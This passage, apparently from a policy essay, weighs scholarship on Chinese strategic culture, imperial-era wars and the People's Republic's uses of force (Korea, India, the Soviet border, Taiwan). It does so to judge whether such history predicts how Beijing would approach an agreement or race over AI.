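Rulers may have ignored the advice in the manuals, so Johnston also studied the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), which faced the Mongols on its northern frontier. Ming officials sent the emperor memorials, or formal written advice, about how to deal with the Mongols. Johnston analysed these with techniques similar to those he had used on the classics. He recorded how officials described the threat, which actions they expected to bring security and how they ranked their options. He then compared these rankings with those in the classics and with what the dynasty did.

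The officials' rankings stayed fairly stable and close to the parabellum ranking, but their practical advice changed with the balance of strength. When the Ming had a clear military advantage, officials tended to favour attack. As the advantage shrank, they turned to static defence and peace agreements, which they often described as temporary fixes. Ming policy followed roughly the same pattern.

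The word "temporary" is important to Johnston's case because an official who valued peace for its own sake would have had less reason to use it. But a memorial was meant to persuade an emperor, and an official who wanted peace but feared looking weak might also have described a truce as a way to buy time.

The historian Joseph Esherick, who reviewed the book in 1997, found a problem in how Johnston coded the memorials. The "offensive" category included "active defence", which, according to a footnote, meant attacking Mongols who were raiding inside Ming territory. Nearly any government fights raiders on its own soil, so advice to do so is weak evidence of a preference for offence. How much the coding changed the result depends on how many memorials recommended only this.

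Esherick also objected that Johnston attributed every call for restraint to military weakness without asking why the army was weak. A real preference for peace could have caused that weakness. If officials who disliked war had kept the army small for decades, their successors would have had to advise caution, and Johnston would have interpreted their caution as that of a parabellum state waiting for better odds.

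These objections narrow Johnston's result, but it is still important. The memorials are hard to reconcile with the idea that Confucian culture made Chinese officials averse to force, though they are weaker evidence that officials preferred to attack whenever they could.

### A surprise blow and a withdrawal

Stevens returned to the same seven books in July 2026 and described a strategic culture that is defensive in strategy but offensive in tactics. In his account, a state guided by the classics puts order at home first and does not seek wars outside its core interests. Once it decides to fight, it strikes first, by surprise and with overwhelming force.

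He finds support for surprise attacks in most of the classics. The *Wei Liaozi* has the line "the army values being first." Huang Shigong recommends attacking so quickly that the enemy has no time to prepare, and Tai Gong recommends attacking where the enemy doesn't expect it. The dialogue between the Tang emperor and his general compares direct force to a solid mountain and indirect force to lightning. A good commander combines the two, using deception and manoeuvre to create an opening for massed force.

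The classics advise withdrawal because long campaigns exhaust the army, impoverish the people and tempt a third state to attack. The *Wei Liaozi* questions why an army must always advance to succeed. Stevens concludes that the ideal is a short, shocking lesson, after which the army goes home while it still holds the initiative.

He thinks several of the People's Republic's border wars fit this pattern. But he also lists islands that China seized and kept, and explains those with advice in the classics about exploiting an enemy's moment of weakness. A reader who can cite one passage when China leaves and another when it stays can explain either outcome afterwards, but could not have predicted it.

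Stevens's definition of strategic culture makes this problem worse because, like Gray's, it includes "modes of behavior". His modern cases therefore illustrate his reading of the classics without testing it.

Stevens admits that he has not shown a causal link between the texts and today's leaders. He writes that such a link would be desirable but is unfeasible to establish in the closed-off Xi era. His evidence is only suggestive. Xi Jinping displayed the *Six Secret Teachings* and the *Thirty-Six Stratagems* among the books on his shelf, and he has adapted Sun Tzu's opening line about the importance of war to the state. But a leader chooses the books on a publicised shelf partly for show, and almost any head of state would agree that military affairs are important.

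### Subduing the enemy without fighting

The most quoted passage in the classics, from the third chapter of *The Art of War*, reads "To subdue the enemy without fighting is the acme of skill" in Samuel Griffith's translation. The Chinese for "subdue the enemy without fighting" is seven characters long, and people have read it in at least three ways.

On the pacific reading, Sun Tzu prefers to avoid war altogether. The strategist Michael Handel wrote that Sun Tzu sought a bloodless victory before war broke out and gave priority to non-military means. General David Petraeus took one verse to mean that the best strategy wins without fighting. Stevens replies that they give this verse too much weight. The verse appears after chapters on planning and waging war, and most of the book is about how to fight cleverly. The preference isn't distinctively Chinese either, since the United States would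 also rather frighten an enemy with an aircraft carrier than fight a long war.

The reading that emphasizes deception is closer to Stevens's own. Soon after the famous line, Sun Tzu ranks four ways to deal with an enemy, from best to worst, as attacking his plans, his alliances, his army in the field and his cities. He also writes that warfare depends on deception. On this reading, subduing an enemy without fighting means outwitting and isolating him until resistance is pointless. Sun Tzu favors this more for practical reasons than out of mercy, since an army that has not fought can still threaten others and land taken intact is worth more than land in ruins.

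The contextual reading is that Sun Tzu meant something much narrower. In The Strategy Bridge's *Sun Tzu's Fighting Words* (2020), John Sullivan, a former US Army specialist on China, argues that the character usually translated as "fighting", *zhan*, meant a pitched battle in which both armies had time to form their ranks. His main evidence is the *Zuozhuan*, a chronicle of 722 to 468 BCE. In 519 BCE the state of Wu defeated three allies of its rival Chu, and the Chu army fled before it had formed up. According to the chronicle, that is why the official record does not call this a battle. Only 31 of the 584 conflicts between states in the chronicle, about 5 percent, count as battles. The rest have names such as attack, invasion, siege and annihilation, and many people died in them.

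Sullivan therefore thinks the verse recommends routing the enemy's soldiers before they can form up. He points out that later in the same chapter Sun Tzu tells a general with five times the enemy's strength to attack, which would be odd advice from someone who wanted to avoid violence.

Sullivan makes a good case that "battle" had a narrow meaning in the chronicle, but he is less convincing about Sun Tzu. The chronicle's comments explain formal rules for recording events, and someone writing advice for generals need not have followed those rules. Sun Tzu also ranks attacking an enemy's alliances above attacking his army, which is hard to reconcile with a purely tactical reading. Sullivan himself says that scholars have reached no consensus on some characters and even whole verses.

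The choice of reading matters to anyone who uses the verse to predict how Beijing would treat an agreement on AI. Someone who reads it in context, as advice on catching an army out of formation, would draw no conclusion about treaties. Someone who reads it as pacific might expect China to welcome an agreement, while someone who reads it as advice to deceive might expect China to sign and then cheat. The verse is compatible with both expectations, so a person who cites it in support of one must have other reasons for choosing that expectation.

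### From old books to forecasts

Many policy writers have nevertheless tried to base forecasts on the tradition. In one of the more careful attempts, Mahnken draws on ancient texts, modern Chinese documents and accounts of crises to identify eight lasting tenets, four about the nation and four about its armed forces. For each, he planned to identify signs that would show whether it still operates, and the implications if it does. One of the military tenets is that secrecy and stratagem can bring a decisive victory over a stronger opponent.

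For example, Mahnken expects China's leaders to overestimate their capabilities because Chinese tradition places China above other nations. They might then use force when they are at a disadvantage. He suggests that the United States might need to display its power "early and often" to prevent this.

This forecast conflicts with Johnston's. A parabellum state watches the balance of strength closely and waits when it is weak, whereas Mahnken fears that China will misjudge the balance and attack. Mahnken uses Johnston's definition of strategic culture, yet the two careful scholars reach opposite predictions about a weaker China, so the tradition does not determine how a weaker China would act. Mahnken acknowledges that culture influences decisions without dictating them, that other countries also value deception, and that careless appeals to culture can replace strategy with stereotypes.

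Ford, who was chief legislative counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee when he wrote, describes realist calculation as the "bones" of Chinese strategic culture and Confucian moralism as its "flesh". He thinks the moralism makes the realism worse, because a leadership that bases its right to rule on its virtue finds it hard to admit error, tends to see opponents as wicked and can justify almost any use of force as self-defence. He calls the result "exacerbated realism" and expects it to make China more willing to use force and less willing to compromise than a state that only calculated its interests.

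In *On China* (2011), Henry Kissinger contrasted chess, in which a player aims for total victory, with Go, in which players surround territory and the winner usually finishes with a modest advantage. He associated chess with Western strategy and Go with a Chinese preference for patient encirclement, which is the stereotype that Johnston objects to.

Japan fits the comparison poorly. People there have played Go for more than a thousand years, and Japanese players dominated the game for most of the twentieth century, yet before the Second World War the Japanese navy planned for a single decisive battle with the American fleet. China also has its own form of chess, *xiangqi*, which a player wins by trapping the enemy general. Someone who started from that game could have concluded that the Chinese favor decisive victory as much as anyone else.

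Other writers rely on resemblances between classical texts and modern Chinese strategy. An article from NDU Press (2014) traces Deng Xiaoping's advice to "hide our capabilities and bide our time" to the *Six Secret Teachings*, and finds some of Mao's maxims on guerrilla war very similar to lines in Sun Tzu. Michael Pillsbury also draws on ancient maxims in claiming that Beijing has a secret plan for supremacy. But people can arrive at similar advice without reading each other, so resemblance alone doesn't show influence. Sullivan quotes the Roman writer Vegetius, who praised generals for avoiding open battle and attacking from hidden positions, much as Mao advised.

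### Whether parabellum is only realism

Because realism makes nearly the same predictions as the parabellum outlook, Johnston may have found nothing that the seven classics are needed to explain.

Johnston accepts the similarity but replies that leaders cannot decide how to respond to the balance of power without beliefs about which threats matter and what force can achieve. Chinese realism also lasted through very different systems of states, forms of government and levels of technology. It continued into the 1990s, when China faced fewer threats than it had for decades. Johnston argues that ideas explain such a persistent habit better than circumstances do.

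The 1990s are a less clear example than they seem, since China's leaders may have continued to think like realists because they still saw a serious threat. They had just watched the United States defeat Iraq with precision weapons, and Stevens reports that the Gulf War led them to adopt new military guidelines in 1993.

Even if Johnston is right about where realism comes from, his reply is of little help in forecasting. Someone who expects China to exploit an advantage will expect it whether they attribute that behavior to Sun Tzu's influence or to the balance of power. The theories would make different predictions if China became safer, since a cultural habit should then fade more slowly than a response to danger. Johnston's work also offers little support for treating China as a special case. He concluded that strategic cultures may differ less between countries than people who study them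 tend to think. Even the word "parabellum" comes from a maxim that goes back to the Roman writer Vegetius.

Ford's theory does make a distinct prediction. If Washington offered a deal that improved China's position in AI but required Beijing to acknowledge publicly that it was behind, a state concerned only with power would accept, while the China Ford describes might refuse. But he derives this sensitivity about status largely from the Party's need for legitimacy and its account of past humiliation by foreigners, so evidence about the modern Party would test his theory better than the Seven Military Classics could.

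### Which books, and who reads them

The choice of texts also affects the result. Books written to teach generals how to win will contain many claims that force works. Starting with Confucian philosophy might lead to a gentler conclusion. Yan Xuetong, a prominent Chinese scholar of international relations, bases his theory of a just international order on the Confucian thinker Xunzi. Scobell adds that Chinese strategic tradition includes Legalism, Daoism, and the legends, plays and novels that most Chinese people know from childhood.

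Johnston can answer that the Seven Military Classics were an official collection, not one he assembled to suit his theory. If Confucian ideas had governed decisions about war, they should have had some practical role in the books that trained officers. The Ming memorials provide a partial check, because many came from civil officials who had spent years studying the Confucian classics for their examinations. If these officials still reasoned like the military writers, the parabellum outlook was not confined to soldiers. But it may have come from common sense about a dangerous frontier rather than from books.

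The hardest part of the argument is linking the texts to China's current leaders. Johnston's evidence is strongest for Mao, who used ancient examples. In 638 BCE the Duke of Song refused to attack an enemy army while it was crossing a river, waited until it had formed its ranks and lost badly. Mao criticised the duke's chivalry more than once, including in his 1938 work *On Protracted War*. This shows that Mao knew the tradition and agreed with its harsher side, but he might have fought the same way without it, since he also drew on Marx, Lenin and long experience of civil war.

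The best evidence about later leaders concerns the armed forces. *Revising China's Strategic Culture* (Ghiselli 2018) examined many articles that Chinese officers and military scholars published in *China Military Science* between 1992 and early 2016. Ghiselli found that some elements of ancient thought were readily apparent in Chinese military doctrine and operations, and that they supported a realist view of the world. This is better evidence of transmission than a resemblance between maxims, because these officers and scholars were using the old texts.

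But Ghiselli's subtitle calls this "cherry-picking". When officers choose passages that suit them, their choice shows much more about their present views than about the power of tradition. An officer who already favours surprise attack can find support in the *Wei Liaozi*, and a diplomat who wants to reassure foreigners can find a line about benevolence. Stevens also describes how events abroad changed Chinese doctrine. The 1973 Arab-Israeli War convinced Chinese planners that Mao's lightly armed infantry could not stop Soviet tanks, and new guidelines followed in 1980, although the classics had not changed.

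### Old traits and present behaviour

The classics support part of the character assumption. Deception, surprise and close attention to the balance of strength are very old ideas in China, and the military tradition was never simply peaceful. The texts also recommend patience, but mostly in the sense of building up strength at home and avoiding exhausting wars. Once fighting starts, they recommend speed. None of them describes a plan for a government to follow unchanged for a century, and *quan bian*, the principle of adapting to circumstances, counts against such a plan.

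The assumption also requires these traits to have lasted and to shape what China's leaders do today, which the texts cannot establish. We can infer even less from them about the civilian officials who would negotiate over AI, because most of the evidence of transmission comes from soldiers writing for other soldiers.

China is behind the United States in computing power. A government that followed the parabellum outlook, Johnston's version of the tradition, would therefore have a reason to accept limits while it was weaker, and to leave or evade them if the balance turned in its favour. That would give Americans good cause to worry about whether an agreement would last. But it would also count against citing the classics to support a race, because it would contradict the claim that China will race whatever Washington does.

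## Evidence from the wars of imperial China

Chinese armies annexed Vietnam in 1407 and conquered much of Central Asia in the eighteenth century. Stevens notes that Chinese leaders from Deng Xiaoping to Xi Jinping have insisted that China has never invaded or bullied other countries, but these conquests show that the claim is false. According to Hayford's *New Chinese Military History, 1839–1951* (2018), research since 1990 has also disproved the idea that China had a strategic culture of avoiding aggressive confrontation.

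Scholars disagree about what kind of power imperial China was. Some describe a mostly peaceful hierarchy in which smaller states acknowledged China's superior rank and China left them alone. Others describe an ordinary great power that expanded when it was strong. People who accept the first account might expect China to use a lead in AI with restraint, while those who accept the second might expect China to use it to dominate.

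### Rank in exchange for restraint

The political scientist David Kang has made the fullest case for the peaceful hierarchy. Under what historians call the tributary system, the rulers of Korea and Vietnam sent regular missions to the Chinese court and asked the emperor to confirm them as legitimate kings. In return, they governed much as they liked. Vietnam sent 74 missions during the Ming dynasty, about one every four years.

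Kang, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy*, argue that China's relationship with Vietnam is a problem for balance-of-power theories, which expect a dominant state either to conquer its neighbours or to frighten them into arming and allying against it. Vietnam lived beside a much larger China for about eight centuries, and for most of that time neither happened. The first Ming emperor left his descendants a list of 15 states not to invade, including Vietnam, Korea and Japan. Vietnamese court annals record 279 violent incidents between 1365 and 1789, more than two-thirds of them internal. Most of the entries on wars with other states come from a single Chinese occupation, from 1407 to 1428.

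These findings show that the peace was real, but not that the hierarchy caused it. To test that, researchers would need to compare this period with one in which Vietnam did not accept a lower rank, and Kang and his colleagues acknowledge that their data contain no such period.

### Counting conflicts by opponent

*Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841* (Kang, Shaw and Fu, 2016) compiled more than 1,100 entries on war and other violence, mainly from Chinese and Korean sources. It concluded that relations among the states influenced by Chinese culture were unusually peaceful and attributed this to a shared Confucian view of the proper order. USC Dornsife's *Early Modern East Asian Dataset* now has about 1,400 entries, including some from Vietnamese sources.

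When Kang, Nguyen and colleagues added the Vietnamese material, they set out rules for classifying each entry by who took part and what kind of violence it was. The participants include established states, pirates, rebels and "nomads", a category that covers Tibetans as well as the Mongols and other steppe peoples. A border skirmish is a local clash without a major mobilisation or an attempt at conquest, and an interstate war involves one or both. In modern databases, a conflict often needs 1,000 battle deaths to count as a war. The annals don't give casualties for each incident, so the researchers had to rely on judgement. In many cases they also couldn't tell who had attacked whom.

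*Why was there no religious war in premodern East Asia?* (Kang, 2014) gives totals by type of opponent from an earlier version of the data, which had just over 950 entries. The totals include 331 uses of force between China and outsiders.

| Opponent | Ming | Qing, to 1841 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steppe and other Central Asian peoples | 192 | 52 | 244 | 74% |
| Pirates | 60 | 1 | 61 | 18% |
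| Other East Asian states | 26 | 0 | 26 | 8% |

The 26 entries in the last row are battles from a handful of wars, including the Japanese invasion of Korea in the 1590s, when Ming troops were defending a tributary. The zero for the Qing dynasty is too low, because a Qing army entered Vietnam in 1788 and lost. Kang, Nguyen and colleagues later coded the fighting there as a war. Even so, China clearly fought its northern and western neighbours far more often than it fought Korea, Vietnam or Japan.

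### Attacking when strong

Yuan-kang Wang offered a different explanation in *Harmony and War* (2011). He studied the Song (960–1279) and Ming dynasties, which historians widely consider the most Confucian. If Confucian ideas ever restrained a Chinese government, they should have restrained these two dynasties. Wang expected power to matter more than Confucian ideas, in line with structural realism, the theory that states base their strategy on relative power because no higher authority protects them.

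Wang's cases mostly support this. According to Smith's review of *Harmony and War*, Wang concludes that Chinese governments took the offensive when they were stronger than their rivals and fell back on defence when they were weaker. Wang measured Ming power by troops, horses, grain, government finances and the number of rebellions. The early Ming emperors fought the Mongols and annexed Vietnam. The dynasty turned to defence after the Mongols defeated it at Tumu in 1449, and later to accommodation. Johnston found a similar pattern in Ming officials' advice, though he attributed it to ideas as well as power.

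Confucian ideas sometimes made war more likely. In the late 1540s the Ming were weak, but the court decided to attack the Mongols, partly because it considered China morally superior and could not tolerate "barbarians" on formerly Chinese land.

Ian Sundstrom, a naval officer who reviewed *Harmony and War* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, agrees that Wang refuted Confucian pacifism but doubts that structural realism explains much. He points out that Wang's own account gives more immediate reasons for several wars. One Song emperor needed support at home, and another was eager to prove himself an able leader. The Ming emperor Yongle invaded Vietnam because he was furious at a usurper's treachery. Power gave these emperors the opportunity to fight, but it didn't determine whether or when they would.

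Sundstrom also notes that the Ming dynasty took more than 20 years to shift its strategy from defence to accommodation, even though it was at its weakest. Three emperors reigned in that time, and the supposedly defensive state launched ten offensive campaigns. He concludes that the theory predicts only that strong states may be aggressive and weak ones probably won't be.

His objection also limits how useful Wang's work is for forecasts about AI. Even if Chinese governments adjust to the balance of power in the long run, a theory that can be wrong about a government's strategy for two decades is little help in predicting how Beijing would respond to an American slowdown of a year or two.

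### Why Vietnam and Korea were left alone

The political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui's first objection to the idea of a Confucian peace is that its proponents confuse philosophy with history. In *Confucian Pacifism or Confucian Confusion?* (2018), she argues that they list Confucian ideals such as benevolence and virtue, then assume that emperors acted on them. Confucius himself never persuaded a ruler to adopt his policies. Emperor Wu of the Han dynasty, who made Confucianism the official doctrine, also sent armies into Korea, Vietnam and the steppe.

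Confucian doctrine did not forbid these wars. Mencius wrote that the Son of Heaven, as the Chinese called their ruler, punishes but does not attack. Since the emperor was virtuous by definition, anyone who defied him lacked virtue and deserved punishment. When Yongle invaded Vietnam, he proclaimed that he was relieving the people's suffering. An emperor's professed reluctance to fight is therefore weak evidence of what he would do.

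Hui also asks why a shared culture would bring peace with Korea when it failed to bring peace within China. Whenever China split into several states, all of them culturally Chinese, they repeatedly fought wars of conquest against one another. The Song court banned the export of books on statecraft to Korea and Vietnam, which suggests that its officials did not expect their neighbours to learn only peaceful lessons from them.

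Hui (2017), in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*, traces China's relations with Korea and Vietnam over two thousand years and finds long periods of peace after Chinese defeats. Her explanation for the peace is that conquest cost too much. The Han dynasty had ruled northern Vietnam and northern Korea as provinces, and later dynasties tried to recover them. Korean kingdoms drove out the Sui and the Tang. Vietnamese forces defeated the Song, the Mongol Yuan dynasty, the Ming and the Qing. After a victory, the Vietnamese usually sent a tribute mission so that the emperor could accept their submission and stop fighting without losing face.

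Kang proposed a test for this explanation. He wrote that if China wanted Vietnam but lacked the power to take it, there should be records of the court debating whether an invasion would be futile. Hui answers that such records exist. The first Ming emperor, with the Mongols' failures in mind, warned his descendants against coveting military glory. Yongle's successor withdrew from Vietnam and cited precedents from the Han dynasty, when the province had also been a burden.

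That is good evidence that the difficulty of conquest mattered, but it doesn't rule out culture. Korea and Vietnam had copied China's centralised bureaucracy, which helped them raise armies and keep those armies under one command. The neighbours culturally closest to China were therefore also among the hardest to conquer, so both explanations predict peace with them.

Hui's comparison with Yunnan, the region north of Vietnam, helps a little. Chinese dynasties had weak control over both regions for centuries before independent kingdoms arose in each. The Mongols conquered Yunnan in 1253. The Ming then claimed it as an inheritance, sent in millions of settlers and gradually replaced the native chieftains with Chinese officials. The same dynasty gave up Vietnam after 20 years of revolt, but no restored kingdom in Yunnan organised comparable resistance.

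### The destruction of the Zunghars

The Qing conquest of the Zunghars, a western Mongol people, shows what an imperial government did when it could eliminate a rival. The historian Peter Perdue gives the standard account in *China Marches West* (2005). The Zunghars were building a state in Central Asia, and the Qing fought them on and off from 1690 to 1757. Treaties with Russia deprived the Zunghars of a possible ally. Lack of food had long limited Chinese campaigns on the steppe, so the Qing built a chain of supply depots that let their troops campaign for longer. When the Zunghar leaders quarrelled in the 1750s, the Qianlong emperor sent in his armies and later ordered massacres. Killing, smallpox and flight destroyed the Zunghars as a people.

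Kang cites Perdue's book to argue that the Qing acted for security, since every ruler had worried about a threat from the north-west. Hui uses the same book to show how emperors justified the war. Qianlong, for example, said he did not approve of war but called this one "unavoidable".

Both can be right. The Qing had real reasons to fear the Zunghars, and the emperor may have believed he was acting in self-defence, but his government felt safe only once the Zunghars were gone. For anyone who worries about what China would do with a decisive advantage, this is the most troubling precedent in imperial history, because it required only a lasting fear and an opportunity to end it, not an ambition to rule the world.

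But the Qing did not go on to conquer everyone within reach. According to the historian Tonio Andrade, they had doubled China's size by 1760, and the country then settled into a century of relative peace (Emory University, 2016). Korea remained a tributary throughout. The destruction of one feared rival is therefore weak evidence that Beijing seeks global dominance.

### What the figure of 3,790 wars counts

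Stevens disputes the claim that China was uniquely peaceful, writing that China's Academy of Military Sciences has recorded 3,790 wars in Chinese history. The figure almost certainly comes from the academy's two-volume chronology of Chinese wars, which is also Kang's main Chinese source. Jonathon Sine has mapped the chronology's contents in *Warfare of Imperial China*, describing about 3,800 military engagements from the age of legends to 1911.

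An engagement is much smaller than a war. A comparable Korean chronology has 100 entries for the Japanese invasion of the 1590s alone. Totals also depend heavily on what compilers include. Sine mentions two other Chinese compendiums, with about 6,200 and 12,800 entries. He says the academy's editors excluded incidents without combat, but Kang warns that some entries involved no use of force.

Many of the engagements were also between Chinese. For 1368 to 1841, Kang counts 488 internal incidents, such as peasant revolts, and 331 uses of force with outsiders. Well over half of the chronology's 831 campaigns in that period were therefore probably internal, which weakens the contrast that Hui (2018), *When Anti-Eurocentrism Becomes Sinocentrism*, draws between them and Kang's list of six major wars.

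The total contradicts the claim that the Chinese rarely fought. It can't show whether China was more warlike than other countries without a count of European or Indian wars made by the same rules. It also doesn't distinguish between invading a neighbour, repelling a raid and putting down a revolt, and a forecaster would need that distinction most.

### One history, opposite forecasts

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how likely China is to go to war with another power in the next ten years, using only its record from 1368 to 1841.

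A forecaster who starts with Korea and Vietnam will find one Chinese invasion on Kang's list of major wars, the 1407 invasion that began the occupation of Vietnam. Adding the war of 1788 makes two in 474 years, which implies about a 4 percent chance of a new war in any decade, so she will forecast peace.

If she starts with the steppe peoples instead, she will find 244 clashes, about five per decade, and forecast that fighting is nearly certain.

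This difference is partly because the first calculation counts wars and the second counts clashes, including small ones. If we count entries in both cases, which is fairer, China had at most 26 violent encounters with other East Asian states, or about one every 18 years, and these were concentrated in a few wars. It still clashed with steppe peoples more than nine times as often. But the data often don't show who started a clash, so the higher number measures how violent the frontier was rather than how aggressive China was.

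The first forecast also depends on who counts as Chinese. The Manchus invaded Korea in 1627 and 1637, before they conquered China and ruled it as the Qing dynasty. Hui points out that Kang is inconsistent in calling these invasions "Manchu" but the later Qing campaigns in Xinjiang a "Chinese" conquest. If the Manchu invasions count as Chinese, the estimate for Korea and Vietnam doubles to about 8 percent per decade.

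The choice of period matters just as much. The rate of clashes with steppe peoples falls from about seven per decade under the Ming to fewer than three under the Qing. An analyst writing in 1420, during the Ming occupation of Vietnam, would have expected more war there. By 1787, an analyst could have predicted continued peace because China had not launched a major invasion of Vietnam for about 360 years, but it invaded the next year. *The Rise and Fall of the Confucian Long Peace* (Gigante, Stone and colleagues, 2025) dates the long peace from 1598 to 1894. This period starts as one war with Japan ends and stops as another begins, so it leaves out the two largest wars between China and Japan in those centuries.

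More data would not show which of China's past neighbours the United States resembles. The United States does not accept a lower rank than China, so Kang's explanation gives no reason to expect peace between them. Nor does the United States raid China's borders, as the Mongols did. On Hui's explanation, it resembles Vietnam, an opponent that China could not defeat without unacceptable losses. A forecast about the United States therefore depends on why China stayed at peace with some neighbours, which these scholars disagree about.

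### From emperors to a Leninist state

The best argument that the imperial pattern continues is that it survived so many earlier changes. Chinese, Mongol and Manchu dynasties with very different institutions all used force to expand when they had the chance. Shi Yinhong, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing whom Hui cites, describes a tradition of total conquest that runs from the first emperor to Mao. The People's Republic inherited most of the Qing empire, including Xinjiang and Tibet, and its claim to Taiwan resembles the earlier dynasties' efforts to recover lost provinces. Its leaders also kept the language of punishment, saying they were teaching Vietnam a "lesson" when they attacked it in 1979.

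Stevens points out that suppressing rebellion was a main task of dynastic armies and remains one for the Party's army. He quotes an old saying that disorder at home invites disaster from abroad, and argues that the Party still fears this combination. A government with that fear may interpret criticism as a foreign threat.

Zhou Enlai, then China's premier, admitted to Henry Kissinger in 1971 that China once had "an expansionist tradition" and had committed aggression against Vietnam, Burma and Korea, but said that its socialist system would prevent this from happening again. China attacked Vietnam eight years later, which makes it hard to rely on that assurance.

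There are stronger reasons to doubt that the pattern carries over. The tributary system is gone, and China's neighbours are now sovereign states whose borders other countries recognise. No steppe people now threatens Beijing. The Party must also answer to a nationalist public and manage an economy that depends on foreign trade, which no emperor had to do. Even the dynasties differed greatly from one another, since the later Ming built walls to keep the Mongols out, while the Qing conquered the Mongols.

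Nuclear weapons make an even greater difference. According to Hui, each dynasty had to learn for itself that invading Vietnam or Korea was ruinous, and it could survive a failed invasion. A war between nuclear powers could destroy both governments within hours, and their leaders know this in advance. If the prospect of heavy losses kept imperial China from attacking its stronger neighbours, it should restrain Beijing far more in dealing with the United States.

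That reassurance would not hold if superintelligence could make a rival's nuclear weapons useless, as some race narratives suppose. The loser of the race might then be as exposed as the Zunghars were in the 1750s, and the prospect of heavy losses would no longer restrain the winner. But other empires besides the Qing have destroyed weaker rivals they feared, so the danger would not be peculiar to China.

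## Evidence from the People's Republic's use of force

The Communist Party has governed China since 1949 and would decide on any AI agreement, so its record should be a better guide than the wars of imperial China. Its soldiers have fought Americans in Korea, Indians in the Himalayas, Soviet border guards on the Ussuri River, and Vietnamese on land and at sea. Over the same decades, it gave up claims to large areas of land disputed with weaker neighbours.

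### Four accounts and six cases

If the parabellum outlook guides Beijing, China should attack weaker opponents, avoid stronger ones and become more aggressive as its power grows.

Scobell's cult of defense leads to a different forecast, that Chinese leaders can be expected to use force readily in a crisis and describe it as self-defence. He summarises their attitude, tongue in cheek, as "Use force sparingly; repeat as often as needed." The forecast rests on six principles that he says influence Chinese strategists, including the primacy of national unification, a heightened sense of threat and a fear of chaos.

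The punishment account, which Stevens draws from the military classics, expects China to strike by surprise and then go home.

In *Power Shifts and Escalation*, Fravel (2008) argues that China fights over territory when its bargaining power is falling. He defines bargaining power as the share of the disputed land a state holds and its ability to project military force over all of it. A government that sees its position weakening has a reason to fight now rather than later on worse terms. That reason is stronger when the land is valuable and when the government faces other threats at home or abroad. On this account, China is most likely to use force when its position is weakening, which is nearly the opposite of the parabellum forecast.

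The table compares the accounts with six cases.

| Case | Parabellum | Cult of defense | Punishment | Falling bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | Poor fit: the enemy was far stronger | Fits | Surprise, but no quick withdrawal | Does not apply: not a territorial dispute |
| India, 1962 | Fits the attack, not the withdrawal | Fits | Fits, except that China gave warning | Fits |
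| Soviet border, 1969 | Poor fit: the enemy was far stronger | Fits | Fits: an ambush with no wider advance | Fits |
| Vietnam, 1979 | Fits the choice of target, not the withdrawal | Fits | Fits, except that China gave warning | Does not apply: the aim was not territorial |
| Taiwan Strait, 1995–96 | Poor fit: China could not take the island | Fits | Poor fit: months of open pressure | Fits |
| Maritime coercion since 2012 | Partial fit: more pressure, but little military force | Fits | Poor fit: China stayed | Mostly fits |

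The cult of defense fits every case because Chinese leaders nearly always describe their use of force as defensive. It usefully describes how they justify force, but forecasters can't use it to predict when they will fight.

The parabellum account, which expects China to wait for favourable odds before using force, has trouble explaining its attacks on stronger countries. In October 1950 Mao sent troops into Korea against a much better-armed American-led force that was advancing towards the Chinese border. He argued that the Americans threatened Manchuria's industry, and that the Party's enemies at home could exploit a long war. In March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri, although Moscow had a far larger nuclear arsenal. Fravel points out that the Soviet Union had doubled its infantry divisions in the region and begun patrolling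 aggressively. It had also invaded Czechoslovakia the previous August, and the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution had weakened China.

In 1995 the United States gave Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, a visa, a month after its secretary of state assured China's foreign minister that such a visa would conflict with American policy. Support for independence in Taiwan had risen from 8 percent in 1989 to 27 percent in 1994. China held large military exercises and fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, which effectively blockaded its two main ports shortly before the presidential election of March 1996. Johnston's *China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992* (1998) reports that many Chinese analysts later concluded that this had backfired. Lee gained votes and China's neighbours became more worried about it. Some analysts thought the only benefit was that future Chinese threats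 would be more credible.

### The Himalayas in 1962

China's war with India is the best case for both the punishment account and Fravel's, and it shows how hard it can be to say who started a conflict.

China and India disputed about 125,000 square kilometres. In 1958 India discovered that China had built a road through Aksai Chin, in the western part of the disputed area. After a revolt in Tibet in 1959, both countries sent more troops to the border. By late 1961 Indian intelligence was reporting that China had set up as many as 21 new posts and gained control of another 4,600 square kilometres.

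In November 1961 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru ordered Indian troops to set up more posts in disputed territory, under what became known as the forward policy. By the end of the following summer they had built 36 in the west, some of them behind Chinese positions, and occupied 3,000 square kilometres. They built another 34 in the east, several of them north of the line India itself claimed as the border.

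China tried to block the Indian advance without a war, but by late August its leaders had decided that only force would stop it. The country was also recovering from the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's failed programme of rapid industrialisation. There had been unrest in Xinjiang that spring, and the Nationalist government on Taiwan had been preparing to attack the mainland. Premier Zhou Enlai thought that China's enemies were exploiting these difficulties.

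In early October India refused for the third time to negotiate without preconditions. Mao told the Politburo on 18 October that a counterattack would stabilise the border and allow a peaceful settlement. China attacked two days later, launched a second offensive in November when India still refused to talk, and then announced that it would withdraw. It may have kept about 1,000 square kilometres that it had not held before.

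Parabellum can explain why China attacked an army it could beat, but not why it gave up most of the territory it had won. The punishment account explains the withdrawal better, although China's blocking positions and requests for talks had given India some warning. Fravel's account best explains the timing, because China attacked after India had steadily improved its position for a year.

But India had adopted the forward policy because China was improving its own position. Fravel lists the Chinese expansion of 1959–61 as a separate use of force. An account that starts in 1959 shows China taking land and then defending it, while one that starts in November 1961 shows India provoking a country in crisis. This is close to a security dilemma, since each government could see its new posts as protecting land it already owned.

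The war did not bring the peace Mao wanted. A Chinese diplomat recalled that Mao expected it to create ten years of stability. Instead, India nearly doubled the size of its army, and in 1967 a battle at the Nathu La pass killed 32 Chinese and 65 Indian soldiers.

Weakness at home doesn't always make Beijing fight. In 1962, the year of its war with India, China also signed boundary treaties with North Korea and Mongolia. In a study of China's compromises, Fravel argues that when the Party felt threatened at home, especially by unrest among ethnic minorities near the frontier, it traded land for its neighbours' help in keeping control. The same insecurity thus made China more willing to compromise with some neighbours and more alarmed by India. Its response seems to have depended on what the neighbour was doing.

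### A lesson for Vietnam

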